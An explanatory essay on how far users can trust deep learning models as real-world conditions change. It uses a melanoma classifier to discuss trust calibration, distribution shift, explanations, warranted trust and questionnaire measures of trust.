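# The trustability of deep learning models as conditions change

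## What trustability, trust and trustworthiness mean

Trustability is users' confidence that a deep learning model will work as intended when real-world conditions change. A deep learning model is a neural network, a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting thousands to billions of numbers, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Doctors, banks and carmakers use such models for decisions with serious consequences. Even an engineer who can inspect every number usually cannot tell why the model gave a particular answer, so users have to decide on other grounds how far to trust it. Many researchers have proposed giving users explanations of a model's answers, and much of the literature on trustability studies how those explanations affect users' confidence.

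A dermatologist sees a patient with a dark mole on his calf. She photographs it through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own lighting, and a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) returns "melanoma" with a score of 67%. She can cut the mole out, watch it for some months or send him home. Published tests may show how often the classifier is right over thousands of images, but she has to decide whether to act on this answer for this patient. She remains responsible for the diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) gives this responsibility as a good reason for clinicians to be cautious about a system whose reasoning they cannot follow.

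DERM, a skin-cancer classifier from the London company Skin Analytics, was due to go live from autumn 2026 in all 18 NHS trusts (public health-care organisations) in South East England, as Stanciuc reported in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (2026). Hospitals there can discharge patients without a dermatologist seeing them if DERM classes their lesions as harmless. In the company's own monitoring data, DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers. By contrast, none of the ten phone apps in one study met benchmarks for accuracy, according to Euronews' *AI-powered apps often fail to detect skin cancer, study finds* (2026). Confidence in skin-cancer AI in general would therefore be badly misplaced for at least some products.

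### Das and Rad's definition

Das and Rad (2020) define trustability as a measure of how confident users are in a model's "intended working" in "dynamic real-world environments". The definition appears in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, their survey of methods for explaining models.

On this definition, trustability is the users' confidence, although the word's ending suggests a property of the model, like durability. Identical classifiers can therefore have high trustability in one clinic and low trustability in another. Das and Rad count experts, developers, law-makers and laypeople among the users, and these groups will rarely have the same confidence for the same reasons.

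"Intended working" requires more than correct answers. Some photographs of melanomas contain a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark beside the lesion, and Chanda and colleagues list both among features that can correlate with a diagnosis by accident. A classifier that identifies melanomas by the ruler can score very well in a test, but it does not work as its makers intended, and it will fail in a clinic where nobody uses rulers.

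The environment can also change. A test result describes images already collected, but the dermatologist's confidence has to extend to next month's patients and next year's camera. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) notes that the system can change too, through repairs and the ageing of sensors and other hardware.

Das and Rad conclude from this definition that knowing why a model made a decision is "of prime importance" for improving users' trust, and they rate a reasoned but sub-optimal decision above a highly confident one with no explanation. This conclusion does not follow from the definition, because a long record of success in many clinics could also give users confidence that a model will cope with change, and an explanation could give them unwarranted confidence in the model. Whether explanations help is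 an empirical question, and most of the experiments on it use terms other than "trustability".

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, call trust calibration the "dominant framing" of research on AI-assisted decisions. Trust calibration is the attempt to match users' trust to what a system can actually do. The version closest to Das and Rad's definition is in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), where calibration concerns whether trust and reliance track a system's capability under the operating conditions that users meet. Other researchers study appropriate reliance, which means that users can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, complain that the field uses "appropriate reliance" and "appropriate trust" interchangeably.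 *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) notes that an earlier paper's description of trustworthiness, as confidence that a model will act as intended on a given problem, is actually a description of trust.

The usual starting point for distinguishing these ideas is *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The dermatologist is in such a situation because she does not know whether the mole is malignant, and her patient could die if she is wrong. If a pathologist had already examined the tissue, the dermatologist would not need to trust the classifier.

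A dermatologist relies on a classifier when she follows its advice or hands it the task. Lee and See borrow from social psychology a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that starting it takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis observe. A dermatologist with forty patients waiting might follow a classifier she doubts, and an observer who only counted how often she followed it would overestimate her trust.

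Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) require a trustworthy system to work properly in a given context. They add a condition about what the user would be justified in believing, which belongs to the theory of warranted trust. Because trustworthiness depends on context, a classifier might be trustworthy for dermatoscope images of moles on the back but not for phone photographs of the sole of a foot.

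Kästner and colleagues give examples of trust without trustworthiness and of trustworthiness without trust. In the first, a judge greatly trusts a system that assesses defendants, although the system is racist. In the second, an elderly driver knows that his navigation system would reliably and safely get him to his destination, but he does not trust it because he is suspicious of new technology.

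Such mismatches lead to two kinds of failure, which Lee and See call misuse and disuse, terms from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as when paper mill operators refused to work with automatic controllers. In the clinic, misuse would be accepting a wrong "benign" and sending home a patient with melanoma, and disuse would be dismissing a correct alarm.

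Lee and See picture good calibration as a diagonal line on a graph, with the system's capability along the bottom and the user's trust up the side. Overtrust lies above the line and distrust below it. They also describe poor resolution, in which a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. This may matter more for trustability than poor calibration does. A dermatologist can have the right level of trust in a classifier in January and trust it far too much in June if it has got worse and her trust has hardly changed.

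Whether a clinician should follow a model's advice also depends on her own skill. In a diagnostic study described in LaGrego's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), a modern skin-lesion model did better than less experienced clinicians but did not match expert dermatologists. It can therefore make sense for a trainee to follow advice that her supervisor should overrule.

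Benk and Sokol object to the whole framing because it assumes someone can tell whether the output was correct. In many decisions nobody can, because the goals are unclear or change along the way. A mole is an easier case, since a pathologist can examine it under a microscope, but the pathologist sees only the moles that a doctor removes. Doctors soon discover a false alarm but may not notice a wrong "benign" for months, so even here users get lopsided evidence about how much trust a classifier deserves.

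### What the classifier outputs

For every image, the classifier computes one raw number per diagnosis in its list. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the raw numbers $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into shares that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raw numbers of 2 for melanoma, 1 for an ordinary mole and 0 for a benign keratosis (a harmless scaly growth) give shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. The confidence score on the dermatologist's screen is usually the largest share. The formula guarantees only that the shares add up to 100%, so the score may not be the actual probability of that diagnosis. Model calibration concerns whether about two thirds of the lesions with a score of 67% really are melanomas, which has to be tested. The shares also add up to 100% when the image shows a disease that was missing from the training images, or doesn't show skin at all. Das and Rad reproduce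 a well-known case in which a model classified a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with high confidence, after somebody added noise too faint for people to see.

To turn a classifier's score into a decision, somebody also has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 603 lesions, 95 of them melanomas, in which researchers set the threshold low to miss few cancers. The classifier flagged 96.8% of the melanomas and correctly cleared only 37.4% of the other lesions. That means about 320 false alarms and 92 true ones, so an alarm meant melanoma little more than one time in five. A dermatologist who reads "positive" as "probably cancer" has misunderstood the classifier, even though it is working as intended.

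### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. Ordinary testing tends to miss it. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* explains that most researchers split one collection of images into training and test sets, and the resulting model may do well only with the same setting, device and patients.

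Shift comes from ordinary differences in patients and cameras. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* identifies the mix of skin conditions and the spread of skin tones as sources. In the studies pooled by *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, classifiers did best in specialist clinics and worst on smartphone images. They also scored 0.07 lower on darker skin, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every diseased case is ranked above every healthy one.

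Sometimes the loss is much larger. *NeuroPlast* trained a classifier on images from Vienna and applied it without changes to images from Barcelona. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas it caught fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. This research model already missed more than half of the melanomas in the Vienna images, so its results don't show how a certified product like DERM would perform. But Pham and colleagues report a similar fall for the best algorithm in an international competition. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates across the diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on a collection closer to the variety seen in clinics.

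When this happens, the dermatologist may see no change on the screen. Pham and colleagues warn that a model that cannot recognise an unfamiliar input may still give a confident answer. A result of "melanoma, 67%" looks the same after the clinic buys a new camera as it did before.

### Forms of explanation

An explanation is information, given with an output, about why the model produced it. Das and Rad define the term more narrowly, as information about how much each feature of the input mattered to the output, which is called feature attribution. For an image, this is a heat map, or saliency map, with one value for every pixel. The dermatologist might see a coloured patch over the lower left edge of the mole. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* covers 26 papers on explainable skin-cancer AI, 17 of which include image-based explanations.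 Chanda and colleagues argue that such explanations show where the model's evidence was but leave the user to guess what it was. If the dermatologist finds an irregular border under the coloured patch, she will assume that the model relied on the border, when it may have relied on the ink mark next to it.

Other systems retrieve past images that have known diagnoses and that the network represents in much the same way as the new image. The dermatologist can then judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant.

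A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For instance, the classifier would have returned "ordinary mole" if the colour had been even. She can learn from this what the answer depends on, provided the change could occur in real skin.

Language models, which generate text, can also give reasons in sentences, such as "the border is irregular and there are several colours". This form is closest to what a colleague would offer, but it is easy to read too much into it, because a model can write a fluent medical argument that played no part in the diagnosis. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output, and it is as much a concern for heat maps as for sentences.

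### Whether explanations make trust track performance

Kästner and colleagues collected a page of quotations in which researchers state or imply that explanations increase trust, and listed reasons why they might not. The user's trust may already be as high as it can go, the user may not understand the explanation, or the explanation may reveal a fault, in which case a fall in trust is desirable. Visser and colleagues similarly complain that work on explanations has concentrated on preventing disuse and neglected overtrust.

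Trust went up among the dermatologists who used Chanda and colleagues' explanations, but the central question is whether an explanation makes trust track a model's performance or only raises it. Suppose the classifier is right on 80 of 100 lesions, and a dermatologist without explanations follows it 70% of the time whether it is right or wrong. She accepts 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. If she is then given heat maps, finds them reassuring and follows the classifier 90% of the time, she accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If the heat maps instead help her spot the errors, she might accept 76 right answers and only 4 wrong ones. Her reliance rises in both cases, and a questionnaire might well show more trust in both, but she tells good advice from bad only in the second. If a new camera then cut the classifier's right answers from 80 to 60, explanations that helped her spot errors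 would make her follow it less.

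## When trust in a model is warranted, and why accuracy does not settle it

Suppose the dermatologist trusts her classifier because the software looks professional. The classifier happens to be very good, so for months she follows good advice. Then an update makes it worse without changing how the screen looks, and she trusts it as much as before. Her trust was flawed even in the good months because it was based on the software's appearance. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2021) gives a definition of warranted trust that identifies this flaw.

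### Trust in a contract

Jacovi and Miller argue that people trust a model to do something in particular, which they call a contract, an idea they take from the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant. Contracts for a melanoma classifier might include "identifies melanomas in dermatoscope images as well as it did in the trial", "works equally well on light and dark skin" and "keeps patients' photographs private". A classifier can satisfy one of these contracts and violate another, so the general question of whether someone trusts it has no clear answer.

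Jacovi and Miller define trust in a model as believing that it can keep a contract and accepting being vulnerable to what it does. A person is vulnerable if she thinks a bad outcome is possible and would mind it. A loan officer who uses a credit-scoring model is vulnerable because an applicant with a good score may still default. Trust requires such a risk, so Jacovi and Miller conclude that asking people whether they trust a model in experiments on trivial tasks does not measure trust. Of the seven collections of language tasks they looked at, all used by researchers to study explanations, only two or three involved enough effort and high enough stakes for trust to matter.

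On this account, people trust a model in order to anticipate what it will do. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are equally large. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin flip. But a loan officer who knows how it does on each group can anticipate its mistakes. She can follow the model for salaried applicants, do the opposite for self-employed ones, and be right 90% of the time. Jacovi and Miller think trust in a model's correctness should mean that the user can tell the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong.

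A contract also has to include the conditions under which it holds. *Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022) gives the example of a friend who got his driving licence in a suburb, borrowed Kearns's car and nearly crashed in San Francisco after driving the wrong way down a one-way street. Kearns still lends him the car to drive in the suburb. The licence was good evidence about suburban driving, and the mistake was to treat it as evidence about driving in general.

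A model can meet the terms of its contract and still leave the user worse off if the contract left out something she cared about. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

### Trust that the model's trustworthiness causes

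Jacovi and Miller call a model trustworthy for a contract if the model can keep that contract. A user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust. In principle, then, making the model better or worse at keeping the contract would change the user's trust.

A well-designed interface illustrates the definition. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, because a company with a large budget can usually afford both. But the interface does not make the model accurate, and a user who trusts the model because of its interface would trust it just as much if the model were bad. Her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. She is lucky that the model is good, and an update or a new camera can make it worse without her noticing.

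The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure users' trust, change the model's performance, and measure trust again. Suppose users rate their trust at 80 out of 100 when the model is right 90% of the time, and the researchers then reduce its accuracy to 60%. If the rating drops to 50, much of the original trust depended on the model's performance. If it drops only to 78, most of the trust came from something other than performance. Benk and Sokol describe this as the typical way to test whether trust is appropriate, although in practice researchers usually measure reliance at the end instead of trust.

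The experiment tests whether trust changes, which is close to what Lee and See call resolution, but not whether trust was at the right level to begin with. A group whose ratings fall from 95 to 65 does as well as a group whose ratings fall from 80 to 50, though the first group may trust the model too much throughout. Users also need some way to notice that the model's performance has changed. A dermatologist who learns of a missed melanoma only months later might fail the test because she had no feedback, even if she would have reacted to it sensibly.

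Distrust can also be warranted, if a model's actual limitations cause it. Jacovi and Miller want explanations to produce warranted distrust as well as trust, since few models will keep every contract users care about. For example, a dermatologist who knows that a classifier performs poorly on the soles of the feet can still use it on backs.

### Reasoning and track record

Warranted trust can come from two sources. One is the model's reasoning, which is the source of intrinsic trust. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its answers, and that process has to match her own idea of good reasoning. Jacovi and Miller compare this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. The patient does not have to understand the studies, as long as she knows that they are respectable and support what the doctor says.

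An explanation alone is therefore not enough to warrant trust. A layperson could follow every branch of a small decision tree for diagnosing moles without knowing whether its criteria are sensible, while an experienced dermatologist would know. But if a heat map misleads the dermatologist about what a model used, her trust only appears intrinsic, because she has not understood the model's true process.

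Extrinsic trust comes from the model's observed behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a strict medical school. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, results from actual use or results on a test set. Jacovi and Miller regard results from actual use as the most realistic, but nobody controls which cases arise. Developers can design a test set for a particular contract, for example to compare a model's performance on large groups of people of different races.

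In each case the user is trusting the evaluation. Jacovi and Miller list three requirements for evaluations that use data: the data must represent the cases that matter, distribution shift must be negligible, and the measure of success must correspond to the contract. Trustability is about what happens when distribution shift is not negligible. A test in one hospital can warrant a dermatologist's trust in a model for similar patients and cameras, but the dermatologist needs some further reason to extend that trust to next year's equipment.

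Intrinsic trust, which is based on knowing how a model works, might still be warranted when conditions change. If a clinician knows that a classifier uses a lesion's shape and ignores the ruler beside it, she can expect it to cope when the clinic stops using rulers. But this helps only with changes whose effects she can work out, and she may not know how a new lens affects the features the classifier relies on.

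### Works properly, and justifiably believed to

Kästner and colleagues build the user's evidence into the definition of trustworthiness itself. A system is trustworthy to a particular person in a particular context if and only if:

- (a) it works properly in that context; and
- (b) the person would be justified in believing that it does, if she came to believe it.

They leave "works properly" vague on purpose. A hiring system has to be fair to count as working properly, even if nobody wrote fairness into its specification. Condition (b) makes trustworthiness relative to people. A new system for detecting cancer might be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who doesn't know how it works. Jacovi and Miller would call the system trustworthy or untrustworthy regardless of who is using it.

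The two accounts can differ on whether trust is warranted. Suppose a company invents the results of a clinical trial, the dermatologist has no reason to doubt them, and the classifier happens to be good. Kästner and colleagues judge justification by what is available to the believer, so she would be justified in believing that the classifier works. It does work, so her trust meets both of their conditions. On Jacovi and Miller's account her trust is unwarranted, because she would have read the same invented results about a bad classifier. Their stricter requirement seems better for a user whose conditions may change, because evidence unconnected to the model's performance cannot alert the user when that performance drops.

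Kästner and colleagues use their definition to argue against the widespread assumption that explaining a system is a suitable way to make people trust it. They accept that some explanations raise trust in some circumstances, but they cite experiments in which explanations had no effect and others in which explanations lowered trust, including one where too much information eroded it. They recommend that developers aim for trustworthiness first. Developers have much more control over how a system works than over a user's prior experience or her colleagues' opinions of it, and a bad system that people trust can do great damage.

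An accurate explanation can still help to justify the belief in (b). Kästner and colleagues regard this as a theoretical point, not an empirical one, because whether a belief would be justified is a question for epistemology (the theory of knowledge). That seems right, but finding out whether a given heat map is accurate and whether the oncologist can learn anything from it requires empirical work.

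### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are right, averaged over whatever cases the testers included. Consider a model that is right on 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. If a proportion $w$ of the cases are common, its accuracy is

$$A = 0.95w + 0.60(1-w)$$

The model is 91.5% accurate in a clinic where 90% of patients have common conditions and the rest have rare ones. The same model is 77.5% accurate in a referral centre with equal numbers of common and rare cases. In the clinic, it makes 85 errors per 1,000 patients, and 40 of those are among the 100 patients with rare conditions.

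Very different models can also have the same average:

| Accuracy on common cases | Accuracy on rare cases | Score with a 90/10 mix | Score with a 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 15% | 91.5% | 57.5% |

A hospital that knows only the 91.5% figure cannot tell which of these models it is buying. If the developer publishes separate figures for common and rare cases, the hospital can weight them by its own mix of cases to estimate roughly how well the model will perform there.

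This calculation assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same, but it often changes. The research model developed in Vienna and tested in Barcelona detected a much smaller share of melanomas in Barcelona. A different mix of diagnoses cannot explain that drop, because it occurred within a single diagnosis. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, writes that developers of early medical models commonly tested them on data from one hospital and mistakenly concluded that they would work in another, when the evidence supported a conclusion only about the first.

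Accuracy also doesn't show why a model gives its answers. Shen mentions an image classifier that used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, much as a better-known one told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The classifier will do well as long as most test pictures of chocolate sauce include a spoon. Predicting that it will miss sauce in a jar requires knowing that it relies on spoons, which can't be learned from its score.

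Finally, accuracy measures only how well a model does one task. A model that is accurate on average may still work less well for one group of patients than for another, or reveal private data. Its confidence scores may also become less reliable under distribution shift, even if they were well calibrated in the original test. Fairness, privacy and calibration are separate contracts, and each needs its own evidence.

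### Testing a model and looking inside it

A user who wants more evidence than one accuracy figure could ask for more tests or for an explanation of how the model works. Shen argues strongly for more tests. According to the paper's title, interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while black-box interaction is both. Interpretability here means being able to understand a model's internal logic, and black-box interaction means running the model on any input the user chooses without seeing inside it.

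Shen arranges people's access to a model on a ladder. At level 0 they do not know that it exists, though it may be making decisions about them. At level 1 they know about it but can run it only in a limited way. They can run it at will at level 2, and at level 3 they can also see how it works. Whatever the level, the aim is to estimate

$$P(\text{the model keeps the contract} \mid \mathcal{B})$$

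where $\mathcal{B}$ is all the evidence the person has about the model's behaviour. Shen calls each piece of evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a behaviour certificate. A certificate might come from a test on new images or from a mathematical proof that a certain design always treats two inputs alike.

Shen's main argument is that level 2 is sufficient for judging whether to trust a model, so level 3 is not necessary. A contract concerns what the model does with certain inputs, and someone at level 2 can run the model on those inputs and see what it does. To show that level 3 without level 2 is often insufficient, Shen points to other fields. Programmers test complicated code even after reading it carefully, and medicine requires trials of a drug however good the theory behind it. Some questions about certain programs can only be answered by running them.

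Users can trust a device without understanding it. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, then gradually stop. These examples are not enough to support Shen's claim that interpretability is unnecessary, because the engineers who designed the pacemaker understand it and can say which conditions would make it fail. Often nobody can do that for a deep network, and the examples do not show whether trust is warranted in that case.

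Shen's claim that black-box interaction is necessary is more limited than the paper's title suggests. Shen accepts that knowing a model's internals can be enough for simple models and simple contracts, and argues that interaction is necessary only for many real problems, where models are complex or the stakes are high.

A person may be able to run a model at will and still lack the inputs she needs to judge whether to trust it. A dermatologist can test a classifier on as many old images as she likes, but she has no images from a camera that her hospital has yet to buy. If the classifier is right on 90% of 1,000 old images, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points. With 100,000 images, it shrinks to about 0.2. Both margins apply only to the old camera. To draw conclusions about the new one, she has to assume that the difference between the cameras does not affect the classifier's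 accuracy, and more old images cannot establish that.

Shen recognises the problem and separates estimation from inference. With plenty of data from the conditions in the contract, a user can estimate the model's performance directly. Without such data, the user has to infer it from substitute data. For example, the user might darken the old images or shift their colours, but has to guess which changes the new camera will bring.

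Shen grants that interpretability can work with little or no data and can help people who cannot yet state exactly what they want from a model. It is especially good at exposing limitations. For example, someone who discovers that a classifier relies on spoons can predict a failure on pictures without spoons before collecting any. Favourable findings are less useful, because even a dozen signs that a classifier uses sensible features do not show that it will succeed. It may combine those features badly or use others that nobody has checked.

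Shen's argument therefore works better as a ranking of evidence than as a statement of what is necessary and sufficient. A direct test on data from the relevant conditions is stronger evidence than any explanation, but when no such data exist, an explanation can suggest what to test. If a heat map highlights a ruler, the dermatologist can photograph the same moles without the ruler and see whether the diagnosis changes. She needs the test anyway because the heat map may misrepresent what the model used, and Shen notes that users must also decide whether to trust the explanation.

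*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) contrasts transparency with computational reliabilism, a rival position in philosophy that accepts that people may never understand how an algorithm works. Its supporters justify belief in the algorithm's outputs by other signs of reliability, such as technical robustness, compatibility with established scientific practice and acceptance among scientists. These signs go beyond a record of past answers, but like that record, most of them come from conditions people have already encountered.

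### Whether people can trust a machine at all

Many philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for models. Following Annette Baier, they hold that we feel betrayed when someone we trusted lets us down, but merely disappointed when something we relied on, such as a car, fails. On the usual view, as Durán and Pozzi summarise it, trust is reliance plus an "extra factor". Philosophers have suggested goodwill, commitment and responsibility as that factor. In this debate, reliance means counting on something to perform, whereas experimenters use the word for the behaviour they observe.

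*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this view to AI. People can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But it cannot betray them, because it has no goodwill towards them and nobody can hold it responsible. Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but not trust it. In one of his examples, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but they would be wrong to trust him.

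Ryan also has a practical worry that if people call a self-driving car trustworthy, its manufacturer may find it easier to blame the car for a crash. He mainly criticises the European Commission's expert group on AI, which asks in its guidelines that the technology itself be trustworthy, along with the people and organisations around it.

The philosopher Pepijn Al considers two replies in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*: some people do have attitudes of trust towards AI, and we trust animals and institutions, which are not human either. Al nonetheless sides with the critics, because today's specialised systems cannot respond to being trusted. Jacovi and Miller defend the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI, though they agree that it has none. This explains why people feel trust, but Ryan would answer that the feeling is misplaced. *Keep Trusting* treats trust in AI and trust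 between people as separate notions with a common core. It argues that "trustworthy AI" should cover the ethical side of how people design and use a system, which reliability alone leaves out.

Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, treat trustworthiness as a property of a network in which people play a fundamental part. *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* similarly treats AI as a complex system within an institution. It restricts trustworthiness to systems that help decide whether a person qualifies for some benefit or harm. Loan decisions clearly fit this description, but diagnosing a mole is a less clear case.

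In this debate, "trustability" has its own meaning. Jonathan Tallant, whose work Jacovi and Miller drew on, and Romaric Jannel have written a paper that separates trustability from trustworthiness. In a comment on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, Jannel explains that they use the distinction to determine when AI systems can be genuine candidates for human trust. For them, something is trustable if it is the kind of thing that people can trust at all. Das and Rad use the word to mean users' confidence that a model will work as intended. Users could have great confidence in a classifier that is not trustable in Tallant and Jannel's sense.

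The dispute changes only the vocabulary of most research on Das and Rad's question. If Ryan is right, experimenters have been studying how people come to rely on models, and their results stand. But the dispute matters when conditions change. Ryan cites Onora O'Neill's point that we judge reliability from past performance, whereas trusting someone commits us to relying on what they will do in future. A human colleague who finds the new camera's pictures odd may stop and say so, because she cares about the patient or feels responsible for the diagnosis. The classifier has no such motive, but its makers can add an alarm for unfamiliar images, and the hospital can check its results after every change of equipment. A dermatologist's confidence in the classifier under new conditions therefore has to rest partly on whether the makers and the hospital do their jobs.

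## How researchers measure users' trust and reliance

Researchers can measure a dermatologist's trust in a classifier by asking her how much she trusts it, and her reliance by watching what she does with its advice. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure that trust with questionnaires.

### Questionnaires

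The most popular questionnaire is a scale of trust in automated systems that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Users rate twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive, that the user is wary of it or that it will do harm. The other seven express trust, for example that the system is dependable, that it provides security or that the user is familiar with it. Many researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 7 counts as a 1, and then average all twelve.

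Some of the statements fit a melanoma classifier badly. One concerns underhanded behaviour, which is hard to imagine in a program that returns a percentage. Another concerns familiarity, but a dermatologist may be very familiar with a classifier because she has spent a year correcting it, which would not indicate trust. The scale was also poorly constructed. It received 6 of 13 points for good practice in George Mason University's database of scales for human-robot interaction. According to the database's reviewers, Jian and colleagues did not define trust, and they tested single words that they later turned into statements, without reporting how they did so or whether they tested the statements.

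Trust ratings respond to how well a system works. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), 270 people each read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Ratings were much higher for the good version of all three. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of an AI system behaving well and one of a different system failing. One failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Whether the AI behaved well accounted for 45% of the variation in trust ratings. These contrasts are stark, though. A harder test would be whether ratings fall when a classifier slips from 90% to 85% accuracy after a change of camera.

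Scharowski and colleagues mainly examined whether the twelve ratings belong in a single score. Jian and colleagues had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, but a statistical model based on that assumption, with one underlying factor, fitted the answers poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, although one measure of its error was 0.103, well above the usual limit of 0.06. People's trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, whereas perfect opposites would give −1.

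A single average can therefore hide a difference that matters. Suppose one dermatologist rates all the trust and distrust statements 6, while a colleague averages 4 on the trust statements and 3.2 on the distrust statements. Both get an overall score of 4.33. The first dermatologist seems to use the classifier a lot and check it carefully, a combination that Visser and colleagues connect with phrases such as "trust but verify" and "healthy distrust". Her colleague may not have much of an opinion. The two factors may partly reflect wording, since all the distrust statements are negative and people can respond differently to negative statements. However, reporting two scores takes no extra effort and avoids the problem.

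The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit organisation that works on security questions. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) lists all nine of its statements. In four, users rate their understanding of what the system should do, how it does it, what it is capable of and where its limits are. The other five concern performance, including whether the system is consistent, helps users reach their goals and rarely surprises them. Measuring understanding and performance separately is useful for research on explanations, because a heat map could make users feel that they understand a classifier better without changing their view of how well it performs.

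TOAST measures only whether users think they understand the system. A dermatologist whose heat maps misrepresent what the classifier used could still give the highest rating to every statement about understanding. Neither TOAST nor Jian and colleagues' scale includes a statement about changing conditions. To measure trustability in Das and Rad's sense, researchers would have to add one or repeat the questionnaire after conditions changed.

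*Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)* (Wischnewski, Doebler and Krämer, 2025) presents a 30-statement scale covering ability, integrity, transparency, lack of bias, vigilance and global trust. The researchers started with 57 statements, cut them to 30 after a study of 883 people, and tested the result on another 1,204. Older scales correlated mainly with global trust and much less with the specific parts, especially vigilance. If vigilance here means how carefully users watch for errors, researchers using an older scale could miss changes in it, including those that a good explanation should produce.

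A thirty-statement questionnaire about a system as a whole can fail to detect differences in trust from case to case. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 British adults judged a skin-lesion classifier's output on 15 images. Each person saw one of five sets of images, and the classifier's performance varied between sets. The set accounted for 6.4% of the variation in people's ratings of individual predictions, but only 0.2% of the variation in their final scores on the Trust in AI Scale. Asking thirty questions after every image is impractical, so *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a three-statement version of Jian and colleagues' scale for studies that need repeated measurements.

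Ratings of individual predictions have a different weakness, which is that lay users who report more "trust" may only mean that they think the prediction is more likely to be right. The British participants used three sliders for each image to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, so either the participants did not distinguish the three ideas or they saw no reason to rate them differently.

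### What users do with the advice

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of cases in which the user's final answer is the same as the system's. However, users can agree with a system without relying on it. For example, a dermatologist who judges a mole harmless may have paid no attention to a classifier that also labeled it harmless.

To measure how a model's advice affects users' answers, most researchers now ask for each answer twice. In this two-step protocol, the user looks at the case and answers alone, then sees the advice and either keeps or changes the answer. The design comes from psychology, where the person who decides is called the judge and the source of advice is called the advisor. In a concurrent protocol, users see the case and the advice together, so researchers cannot tell what they would have answered without the advice.

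Suppose a dermatologist classifies 100 lesions as melanoma or harmless in the two-step protocol. She is right on 70 at first, and the classifier is right on 80.

| Her first answer | Classifier's advice | Cases | Her final answer is right in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

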